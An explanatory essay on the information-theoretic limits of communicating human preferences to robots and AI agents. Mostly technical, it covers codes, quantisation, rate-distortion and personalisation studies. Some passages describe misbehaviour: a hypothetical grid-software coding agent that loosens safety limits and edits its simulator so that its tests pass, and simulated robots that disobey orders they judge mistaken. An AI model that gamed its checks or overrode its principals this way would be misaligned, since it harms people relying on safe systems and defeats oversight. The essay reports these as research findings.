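Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. A literal person pursues the reward, while a pedagogic person chooses acts that will teach the robot. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement,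 a robot that assumes the person is literal raises the probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic raises it to 1, and if the person was literal, it may be certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic robot's mistake is at least as costly in any game with a shared reward. Write U(H, R) for the reward that person H and robot R earn together, with subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

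U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best reply to H₁. The second holds because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The third holds because R₀ is the best reply to H₀. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. This fits the cooking game, where a robot that expected people to act alone still made the right dish when they taught it without mistakes.

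Milli and Dragan tested the theory on paths that 60 online participants had taken across a grid in an earlier experiment. Each of three tile colours could be safe or lose the participant two points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants were paid only for their own score. Others were also paid for the score a learner would get after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second.

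But the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, which the theorem does not predict. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is still surprising because the pedagogic robot used a leading model from cognitive science, with settings chosen to fit these participants. Part of the explanation is that people varied, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways.

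Milli and Dragan built a model of the participants that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted their paths much better, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. They explain this with a small example in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet assigns a lower probability to the true reward functions (12.5% against 14.8%). The better predictor does better on acts that already reveal the reward function under either model, and worse on ambiguous ones. This weakens the case for trying to make a robot safe by fitting its model of people more closely to data.

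### Do small mistakes about people stay small?

Even a literal robot's model of how people act on their preferences will be partly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one about such errors. They measured the gap between the model and the real person by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

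The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still have a true θ far from the robot's estimate. But this person would have to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result needs an extra condition, which roughly means that if an option becomes more rewarding, the person never becomes less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under the exact version of this condition, which they call strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the estimate of θ is at most

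(2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person and the model)

where c is a positive constant that depends on the person and the model. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in θ. In simulated tasks and with real human data, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward function.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the inferred reward function passes a given threshold, and concluded that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues' guarantee holds only under their condition, and Hong and colleagues themselves found simple navigation problems that violate that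 condition.

The kind of mistake also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who plans only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further off. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

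So misreading ordinary behaviour is not always a minor error. It is more likely to be minor when the robot only has to imitate the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an imitator doesn't need to infer the person's true preferences, as long as what it infers helps it copy them. Errors become more dangerous when the robot uses an inferred reward function to do something new.

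Arbitrary codes still look worse. Their meanings can change abruptly as θ changes, so they need not satisfy the condition behind Hong and colleagues' guarantee. Even a simple swap of left and right can cause a large error. If a person never makes a wrong move, a robot with the swapped code expects the opposite of everything they do, and the KL divergence between their behavior and the robot's model of it is infinite.

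### Can a code be made safer?

The simplest protection is to repeat the message. Suppose that people in the paperclip game hit the wrong button one time in ten, and that the agent goes by the majority of three presses. The chance of a wrong majority is 2.8%. This protects against slips, but it makes a swapped code slightly worse, because the agent now receives the wrong meaning more reliably:

| | One press | Majority of three |
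|---|---|---|
| Both sides use the same code | 63.0 | 66.2 |
| The agent has the meanings swapped | 27.0 | 23.8 |

Error-correcting codes protect against slips more efficiently. Four left-or-right moves can send one of 16 messages, and if one move in ten goes wrong, the message arrives intact 66% of the time. The Hamming code adds three check moves that let the robot find and reverse any single mistake, which raises this to 85%. The check moves make messages longer, while Huffman coding makes them shorter by removing redundancy, so the two methods work against each other. In the Huffman code above, a single wrong move can turn "right, right, left" into "left, right, left", which the robot would read as two separate messages. Error correction also assumes that both sides have the same codebook, and it can't detect when their codebooks differ.

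Reading the message back can reveal a swap if the agent doesn't reply in the same code. If the person presses green and the agent flashes green, the person will confirm it, whatever the agent takes green to mean. The agent should instead show what it plans to do, for example by announcing a batch of 90 paperclips. Leike and colleagues proposed something similar for complex tasks, in which one part of the system writes a readable plan, the user can approve it, and another part carries it out.

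If the person in the paperclip game can reject the announced batch and get the other large one, and the agent misunderstands "yes" and "no" 5% of the time, the expected reward is 65.25 however likely the buttons are to be swapped. In a game this small, the person's "yes" or "no" conveys everything the buttons were meant to, so the buttons are redundant. Reading back is more useful after a message of 42 moves, when a single "no" can stop a serious mistake. But the person then has to judge a plan based on ten weights, and may miss an error that matters only in unusual situations.

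An agent also needs a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell analysed a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or show its plan to a person who can stop it. The robot expects to benefit from showing the plan only if it is uncertain how good the plan is and expects the person to judge well enough. The same applies to uncertainty about a code. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the buttons are swapped, its expected value is 63 if it acts immediately and 67.5 if it can check without error. If it is sure of the code, its expected value is 67.5 either way, so it has no reason to check, even if the buttons are in fact swapped.

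Uncertainty helps even when the agent can't ask. After the button for a low θ, an agent that puts the chance of a swap at q should estimate the mean of θ as

0.25(1 − q) + 0.75q = 0.25 + 0.5q

It makes staples while this is below 4/9, which again means q is below 7/18. When q is between 7/18 and 11/18, it ignores the button and makes 50 of each item, and above 11/18 it reads the code in reverse. If q is accurate, the agent never expects less than the 50 it would get with no signal. But the agent has to get q from somewhere, and an agent that sets q at 10% when the buttons are swapped will make the wrong batch every time, unless later evidence about the person's preferences changes its beliefs.

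## How finely must preferences be divided?

In the room-cleaning code, the owner had to give every room a priority of 0, 1 or 2. An owner whose real priority for the hall is 1.4 sends a 1, and the robot never learns about the other 0.4. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that a code can only be as good as the designer's way of dividing up the space of reward functions. Finer divisions need longer messages, so the designer has to work out how much precision the agent can use.

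### Rounding one weight, then ten

Let θ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and give the person n buttons that each cover an equal cell of that range. After a press, the agent takes the midpoint of the cell as its estimate. The difference between θ and the midpoint is the quantisation error. It is never larger than 1/(2n), and every value up to that limit is equally likely, so the mean squared error is

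n × ∫ x² dx, from −1/(2n) to 1/(2n), = 1/(12n²)

The square root of this, a typical error, is 0.144 with two buttons, 0.029 with ten and 0.0029 with a hundred. Doubling the number of buttons requires one more bit and halves the typical error.

Most reward functions have more than one weight. With d weights at n levels each, there are nᵈ combinations, and a message needs d × log₂ n bits to pick one out. Ten weights at 100 levels each take 66.4 bits, or 42 three-way moves in the maze code. Halving the error in all ten weights takes ten more bits, one for each weight. If the same 66.4 bits have to cover twenty weights, each weight gets only ten levels, and with forty weights each gets about three.

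### What does a rounding error cost?

Let r be the person's reward function and r̂ the rounded version that the agent decodes. Let ε be the largest difference between them for any action in any state. Write V(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π earns under r, and V̂(π) for its total under r̂. Each step adds at most ε to the difference, and the discount factor γ shrinks later steps, so for every policy

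|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Now let π* be the best policy under r, and π̂ the best under r̂, which is the one the agent follows. Then

V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy beats π̂ under r̂. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The factor of two arises because rounding can make the best policy look worse than it is and another policy look better. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) prove a more general version, in which the agent may also be wrong about how the world responds to its actions, and credit it to Müller (1997).

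For example, suppose there are ten weights between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a feature also between 0 and 1. The reward per step is then at most 10, and with γ = 0.9 the total is at most 100.

| Levels per weight | Bits | Largest reward error ε | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 1.67 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 66.4 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

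With γ = 0.99, every loss in the table would be ten times as large, but so would the total the agent can earn.

The cleaning robot shows that the bound is sometimes exact. An owner with θ = 0.55 gets 0.55 from a slow run and 0.45 from a fast one. If the code rounds θ to 0.5, the two runs score equally and the robot may run fast. The owner then loses 0.10 on every clean, which is twice the rounding error of 0.05, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted losses add up to 1.0. But if the code rounds θ from 0.85 to 0.80, an error of the same size, the owner loses nothing because the robot still runs slowly.

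So the bound is safe but often far too pessimistic. It also depends on the single worst error, even if the agent will hardly ever meet the situation where it occurs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) instead bounds regret by a constant times an average difference between two reward functions. The constant has to be large if the agent's policies lead it into situations that the average treats as rare.

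### Cells that follow decisions

The cleaning robot chooses between only two runs, so two buttons divided at θ = 0.5 remove all its regret. Using 101 buttons for 101 equal cells cuts the mean squared error by a factor of about 2,550 but raises the average regret slightly, from zero to 0.000025. The middle cell contains 0.5, so the robot can't tell which run the owners in that cell prefer, and it picks the wrong one for half of them. The position of the cuts can matter more than their number, as it did in the paperclip game with its cuts at 4/9 and 5/9.

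If an agent has to choose once among K options, K cells are enough however many weights the reward function has, because the person can name the option they want. With eight options this takes 3 bits, compared with 66.4 bits to specify ten weights at 100 levels each.

Sending a reward function is still useful because most agents have more than one decision to make. If the agent will face many different situations with eight options in each, naming the best option takes 3 bits per situation. From the 23rd situation on, the list of instructions is longer than the list of weights, and the person would also have to foresee all 23 situations. Equal cells are a reasonable default when nobody knows what the agent will have to decide, but they are wasteful if someone does know.

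Equal cells also waste signals on preferences that few people have. Suppose that 90% of owners have a θ between 0 and 0.2, spread evenly, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the rest of the range. If a designer with ten buttons assigns five to each group, the mean squared error is 60% lower than with ten equal cells. For more complicated priors, engineers use Lloyd's algorithm, which assigns every θ to the nearest estimate, moves each estimate to the mean of the values assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. But this minimises the error in θ, which is not the same as minimising regret, as the example with 101 buttons shows.

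### How many bits are worth having?

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, handles both concerns at once. The designer chooses a measure of loss and a tolerable average loss D, and the theory gives the smallest number of bits that can achieve it:

R(D) = min I(θ; a), over all ways of choosing a from θ with average loss ≤ D

Here a is the receiver's output, such as an estimate or an action. Information theorists call the number of bits the rate and the loss the distortion. R(D) never rises as D grows, because allowing more distortion never requires more bits.

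How finely preferences must be divided depends on the choice of loss. Reaching zero squared error in θ would take infinitely many bits, while the cleaning robot needs only one bit to reach zero regret. With no information, the robot's average regret is 0.25. Returns diminish quickly between zero and one bit, since 0.54 bits are enough to reduce regret to 0.031, which is seven eighths of the possible improvement.

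The best use of those 0.54 bits is to let the mistakes fall on owners who hardly care. The exact solution has the robot run slowly with probability

exp(βθ) / [exp(βθ) + exp(β(1 − θ))]

with β = 5. This is the noisy-choice model again. An owner whose presses follow that model therefore makes mistakes in the least harmful way possible for the amount of information they send. Compare an owner who hits the wrong button one time in ten whatever their θ. Their presses convey almost as much, 0.53 bits, but leave an average regret of 0.05. (A person can't press half a button, of course. R(D) is a limit that codes approach only when one long message covers many owners or many decisions.)

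Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, applied the theory to an agent that chooses its own learning target. Their agent picks repeatedly from a set of options with unknown average rewards. The usual goal is to identify the best option, but with hundreds of options this can take more information than the agent can gather in a reasonable time. Instead, at each step it computes a target action that minimises

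(bits needed to identify the target) + λ × (expected squared regret of the target)

The designer sets only λ. At λ = 0, the agent ignores reward and acts at random. As λ grows, its behavior approaches Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best.

In simulations, a low λ made the agent settle quickly for a decent option. Some intermediate values led it to the best option faster than Thompson sampling, even though the agent sought less information. Arumugam and Van Roy also proved a limit on regret with two parts, one for the difficulty of learning the target and one for how far the target falls short of the best action. Their agent learned from rewards, not from a person's signals, and its actions had no delayed consequences. Still, the principle is close to the one Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used to decide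 when a chatbot should ask a question.

### Coarse by choice

If the two sides want different things, their incentives limit the message, as the number of buttons does. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982 with a sender who knows θ and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Suppose the sender always wants a slightly higher action than the receiver would choose. A sender with a precise vocabulary would exaggerate, and the receiver would stop believing the precise messages. In equilibrium, the range divides into intervals, and the sender reveals only which interval θ is in. In their standard example, a difference of 0.05 between the two ideal actions allows at most three intervals and a difference of 0.01 allows at most seven, no matter how many words the sender has.

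This limit disappears in Lewis's signalling games and in assistance games, where the two sides share the same interests. A person has no reason to exaggerate to an agent that shares their goals, but they have one if the agent's designer has other goals. For example, if a cleaning company has built its robots to run a little faster than owners would like, owners have a reason to claim that noise bothers them more than it does.

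### Seven answers or 2,500

A person with two buttons can send more than one bit by pressing more than once, but repeating the same report adds no information. An owner with θ = 0.8 who presses red for "above 0.5" will press red every time, so the robot learns no more about θ from a thousand presses than from one.

One solution is for the robot to change the question after each answer, asking first whether θ is above 0.5, then whether it is above the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Each answer halves the interval, so seven answers narrow it to a width of 1/128. The owner doesn't need to know their θ as a number. To find out whether it is above 0.75, the robot can ask whether they would rather have one slow run or three fast ones. They would prefer the slow run exactly when θ is greater than 3(1 − θ), which is when θ is above 0.75.

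The other solution is random rounding. The owner with θ = 0.8 rolls a ten-sided die and presses red on 1 to 8. A single press is a poor report of θ, but the share of red presses approaches 0.8 over many presses. The standard error of that share after N presses is √(θ(1 − θ)/N), so when θ is near 0.5, the owner needs about 2,500 presses to reduce the error to 0.01. For a similar reason, audio engineers add random noise to a signal before rounding it.

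Mistakes affect the two methods differently:

| | No mistakes | One answer in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Successive halving | 7 answers | 48% chance that all 7 are right; 82% if the agent asks each question three times and goes by the majority |
| Random rounding | About 2,500 answers | About 3,900 if the agent knows the error rate; a lasting bias if it doesn't |

Halving is fragile because it never returns to a half it has ruled out. If the owner with θ = 0.8 gets the first answer wrong and the other six right, the robot's estimate ends up just below 0.5. An agent that keeps a probability distribution over θ, and updates it after each answer without ruling anything out, can recover from this mistake. But at 0.53 bits per answer, it still needs at least about 13 answers to gain seven bits. With random rounding, a mistaken press shifts the average only slightly. However, an agent that doesn't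 account for errors will eventually settle on 0.74 for this owner rather than 0.8, and more presses won't correct it.

People probably make more mistakes on questions close to their own θ. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 5, this owner answers the first question correctly 95% of the time, but the question about 0.75, which is close to their θ, only 73% of the time. Halving therefore steers the agent towards the questions that people answer least reliably, although the later answers also matter less.

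The same unreliability can act as random rounding without the owner having to roll a die. An owner with θ = 0.6 who follows the model will ask for a slow run 73% of the time, and one with θ = 0.8 will do so 95% of the time. If neither made mistakes, their presses would be identical. But the agent has to know β to infer θ from these percentages.

If a designer can ask questions, halving seems clearly better, since hardly anyone will press a button 2,500 times. Random rounding makes more sense for a crowd. If 2,500 people each press once, the designer learns their average θ to within about 0.01, but doesn't learn much about any one of them.

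### Fitting a chatbot user's weights from fifteen choices

With a chatbot, the designer usually doesn't know which features people care about, let alone their weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, dealt with this by learning a small set of reward components that all users share. Their method, PReF, gives a response y to a prompt x the reward

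r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_J φ_J(x, y)

Each φ is a shared component, such as a score for brevity or formality, and the θs are one user's weights. It works in three steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of responses from many users, and arrange them in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. A standard matrix method finds a few patterns that explain most of the table, and further training turns these into a neural network that computes the φs for any response.
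2. Show a new user pairs of responses and fit their θs to the choices, with the components held fixed. The method picks each pair to be the one whose outcome it is least sure of.
3. Use the fitted reward function to steer the chatbot's responses, without retraining the chatbot.

In one test, using more than about six components brought little improvement. Fifteen actively chosen questions did as well as more than 40 random ones. With simulated users, the personalised responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 answers and 85% after 20.

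They then recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. They used the first 15 choices to fit the weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Fifteen binary choices carry at most 15 bits, or 2.5 bits for each of the six weights, which is enough to distinguish five or six levels. A very coarse estimate of a person's preferences may therefore be enough to improve on the default response.

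The improvement may not have come from knowing the individual, because the study compared the adapted responses with GPT-4o's defaults, not with responses adapted to the average volunteer. If most people liked the same changes, the method could have beaten the defaults without learning anyone's individual preferences. The components also came from simulated users, who differ from one another more neatly than people do. These users were built from 84 combinations of traits, such as liking long or short answers.

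Later results make this worry more serious. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On two large sets of choices by real people, PRISM and Community Alignment, deleting the personal part changed accuracy on new choices by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. Fitting personal weights to five choices by a new user made predictions about 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone, and even 50 choices brought no gain.

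Their method can find personal preferences when these are strong. With 60 artificial users who often disagreed, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, the method found those too. They caution that real differences could be weaker, or take a form their model can't express. They did not test PReF itself, but they did test LoRe, a similar method, and found that its published code formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones, so a model could spot the rejected response by its brackets and quotation marks. With this fixed, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

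Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tested PReF in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by users it had trained on but only 81.1% of choices by new users. A single reward model for everybody predicted 90.5% of new users' choices. PReF's shared components were evidently good enough, and the difficulty was in estimating a new person's weights. The comparison is a little unfair to PReF, which had to use a fixed set of past choices instead of picking its own questions. Lee and colleagues' method treats a user's tastes as a probability distribution instead of a single point, which raised accuracy for new users to 95.1%. On real PRISM users, however, it reached 61.6%, against 60.2% for the single model.

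Other researchers are adapting the approach to scarce data. For image generation, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) also adds a personal deviation to shared weights, which keeps the estimate close to the average when a user has made only a few choices. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a ranking model that uses no labelled choices from the user and still matches the strongest methods that do.

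On balance, a few binary answers can identify a person's preferences well when people differ in only a few known ways. The evidence that real chatbot users differ mainly in a few such ways is much weaker than the simulations suggest.

### What no resolution repairs

The cleaning robot could not learn that it was frightening the cat, however fine the signals were. In the example with ten weights, the cat could be an eleventh feature, to which the owner gives a weight of 0.3. Because the robot's model leaves this feature out, the reward error can be as large as 0.35 with 100 levels per weight. It could still be as large as 0.30 if the owner sent the ten weights with perfect precision. With γ = 0.9, infinitely many extra bits would lower the largest possible loss only from 7 to 6.

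The gap also distorts how the robot interprets what its owner says. Suppose the owner orders a route that is both slower and louder than another because it avoids the cat's basket. No value of θ between 0 and 1 makes that route the best, so a robot that considers only noise and speed has to conclude that the order was a mistake.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this problem in simulation. In each round, a person orders one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the person would like best. The reward depends on ten features of each action, and the robot estimates their weights from the orders so far. Always obeying is best if the person never makes mistakes, but if they do, a robot that estimates weights for the right features can earn more by sometimes disobeying. In the simulations, its advantage over a blindly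 obedient robot grew as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best.

They then gave the robot the wrong number of features. With irrelevant extra features, the robot at first obeyed more often than it needed to, but it eventually gained the full advantage. When features were missing, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A wrong assumption about the reliability of the person's orders didn't change the behavior of a robot that acted on the weights that best fitted those orders, because the error scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves their ranking of the actions unchanged.

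Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. This conflicts with the need for short messages, since every extra weight at 100 levels adds 6.6 bits. But omitting a necessary weight is much worse than including a superfluous one, because it can lead the robot to disobey sensible orders, while a superfluous weight only requires a few more answers from the owner.

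They also propose a way for the robot to detect the problem. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether any set of weights, fitted to that order alone, would have made it choose the same action. With the right features, such weights should almost always exist, because a single order is easy to explain. If the check fails too often, the robot assumes its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were.

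The test catches only gaps that make an order look senseless. If the owner's route round the cat's basket is also the quietest one, the order will look sensible, and the robot will raise its estimate of θ and learn nothing about the cat. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the same difficulty in a company, which takes a long time to discover an unintended consequence and then a long time to build a measure of it into the system.

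## How much information does the agent need before it acts well?

Extra features protect an agent from gaps like the one in the frightened cat example, but each one requires more bits from the person. The assistive bandit, the earlier game with four options, is small enough to work out precisely how few bits an agent needs. The robot sees only the person's suggestions. The person is still learning what they like, so at first they have almost nothing to report.

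### What a suggestion reveals

A person who follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule reveals each reward through their next suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that this lets the robot perform as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

A person who follows this rule without help wastes a fixed share of rounds forever. With the right robot, their regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the slowest growth any player can guarantee.

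The person could also use their suggestions purely as a code for rewards, suggesting option 0 whenever the last reward was 0 and option 1 whenever it was 1, regardless of which option produced it. Someone whose favourite is option 3 would never suggest it, but the robot could still find it as quickly as if it saw the rewards itself.

In the simulations, regret was 3.5 with help and 3.2 with the best unaided strategy. Chan and colleagues attribute the higher regret to their training method, which finds only an approximately optimal robot.

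### The fewest bits that will do

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum for how much the suggestions must convey. Suppose there are N options, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one with probability f. Now imagine that someone who knows the answer corrects the robot. They first tell it whether its pick was right, which takes at most

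h(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

bits on average. If the pick was wrong, they also name the best of the other N − 1 options, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits and happens a fraction f of the time. The uncertainty left after the pick is therefore at most h(f) + f log₂(N − 1). At the start it was log₂ N, so the suggestions must have conveyed at least

log₂ N − h(f) − f log₂(N − 1)

bits about which option is best. Chan and colleagues use a simpler and slightly weaker version, (1 − f) log₂ N − 1, which follows because h(f) is never more than 1. With four options, the two versions give:

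| Chance of a wrong pick | Bits needed, full version | Bits needed, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (pure guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 1.90 | 0.98 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The simpler version is much weaker when N is 4. With 1,024 options and a 10% chance of error, the two versions are much closer, at 8.5 and 8.0 bits.

A single suggestion from a menu of four could carry the full two bits, but the person can't pass on what they don't yet know. If every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an option gives a reward 80% of the time on average if it is the best of the four and 40% if it isn't. Even a suggestion that conveys the first reward perfectly therefore carries only about 0.09 bits about which option is best. At that pace, it would take about 15 rounds to collect the 1.37 bits needed for a 10% error rate. So most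 of the 3.5 in regret comes from trying options out, and no code can remove it.

Chan and colleagues also checked whether information predicts performance. For about a dozen simulated ways of choosing, they measured how much the first five suggestions revealed about the best option and compared this with the regret once a robot was helping. The correlation was −0.82, so more informative suggestions went with less regret. In general, the less randomly a person chose, the easier they were to help. Most of the dozen were variants of two standard strategies, and a different selection might give a different figure, but Fano's inequality also suggests a negative correlation.

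### Enough bits, wrongly read

A robot can receive plenty of information and still act badly. Most methods for learning preferences assume that people already know what they want and make only occasional mistakes. Chan and colleagues trained a robot on such a person, then paired it with five kinds of people who were still learning what they wanted. Four of the five did worse than they would have alone. Someone who mostly suggested the best option so far lost 3.95 in reward. Someone who used win-stay-lose-shift lost 1.97, even though their suggestions revealed every reward they had received.

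The error also appears in the robot's beliefs. After five choices by a person still learning their preferences, a robot that assumed the person already knew them often gave the true success rates less weight than it had before seeing any choices.

For example, such a pair can get stuck on the worse of two options. The first is known to succeed half the time. The second succeeds 80% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. The person tries the second option once, with a one-in-five chance that it fails. If it fails and they always go with the best record so far, they return to the first option and keep suggesting it. A robot that takes frequent suggestions as a sign of settled taste keeps choosing it too. The person then never sees the second option again or gets the evidence that would change their mind.

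Chan and colleagues prove that a robot eventually finds the best option if it tries every option occasionally, less and less often over time, and otherwise follows the person's most frequent suggestion. The proof assumes that the person suggests the option with the best record more often than any other. In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either picks an option or lets the person pick. A robot trained on this version first sampled every option so that the person could find out what they liked, then watched them choose, and finally stuck with what looked best. A robot trained on people who already knew their preferences skipped the sampling. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell compared the learning person to an alien who has never had tea or coffee, whose first choice of drink is weak evidence of what they will want next week.

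All of this assumes that the robot never sees a reward. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant sees the reward from each round, but not what a different response would have earned. It can learn by trial and error what to do after each signal, so it needs less information from the signal. The assistant's guarantee weakens each time the person changes their signalling strategy, because the assistant has to learn again. So in their method, the person changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly.

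### Instructions for an agent that can do almost anything

Naming the best of four options takes two bits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a very capable agent in a complicated world, the necessary message becomes prohibitively long. Their model has four steps:

1. A designer has a true reward function, r*, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, and only the outcome counts, however the agent brings it about.
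2. The designer sends the agent a message of k bits about r*. It could be a file of choices between pairs of outcomes, a list of principles or a formula in code.
3. The agent builds its own reward function, r̂, from the message.
4. The agent learns exactly how the world works and carries out the plan that scores highest under r̂.

The agent's reward function r̂ can't contain more information about the designer's preferences r* than the message does, so the message length k must be at least I(r*; r̂), the mutual information between r* and r̂. If the designer can vary the length of the message, the average length can be slightly below this bound, but for a message of two million bits the difference is at most about 23 bits.

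Marklund and colleagues examine how bad it is to send an agent too little information by comparing two robots that have none about human preferences. A humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random reward function rearranges the world to suit that function, and the result is probably nothing like what a person would want. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that lies somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

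The gap between the two levels can be small. In the paperclip game, an agent that pursues a randomly drawn θ earns 45.6 on average, and one that always makes the mixed batch earns 50. But much more can go wrong in the paper's own example, a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its reward function counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would be very unlikely to get a code change accepted.

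### 2.3 million bits

The main theorem gives the fewest bits that can keep the average true reward at or above a threshold v:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here b is a baseline, equal to the average an agent would earn by pursuing a reward function unrelated to the designer's, plus half a standard deviation. The bracket is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability v and one with probability b. It measures how much information it takes to do better than the baseline. The other factor depends on attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that understood the world could bring it about, averaged over the worlds that might be real, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

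Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The bracket is

0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

and multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. The two factors behave very differently when the numbers change:

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Fewest bits | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 23 | 3 bytes |
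| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 | 290 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 million | 500 kilobytes |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million | 690 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | 290 megabytes |

The length of the message depends far more on attainability than on the baseline. The message becomes ten times as long if attainability is ten times lower, but less than twice as long if the baseline is ten times lower.

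### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues first prove a simple case, which a shopping trip can illustrate. Suppose there are a million wine shops, each with a large stock, and each wine is sold in only one of them. One wine in a hundred is drinkable. You send an agent to buy a bottle, but you must write its instructions before you know which shop it will visit. Any particular wine then has a one-in-a-million chance of being available.

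The instructions amount to a ranking of all wines, and the agent buys the highest-ranked bottle in whichever shop it reaches. So the ranking determines in advance which bottle it would buy in each of the million shops. If the ranking contains no information about your taste, that bottle has a 1% chance of being drinkable. Raising that chance to 50% for one shop takes at least 2.33 bits of information about that shop's stock.

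The agent can't infer from one wine whether another is drinkable, so information about one shop doesn't help it in the next. At 2.33 bits per shop, the total for a million shops is 2.33 million bits.

Giving every shop an even chance of a drinkable bottle takes fewer bits than guaranteeing one in half the shops and ignoring the rest, though both succeed half the time overall. A guarantee takes log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, for each shop covered, so covering half of them takes an average of 3.32 bits per shop. An even chance takes fewer because you don't have to control which bottles turn out badly.

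### Is that too much to ask?

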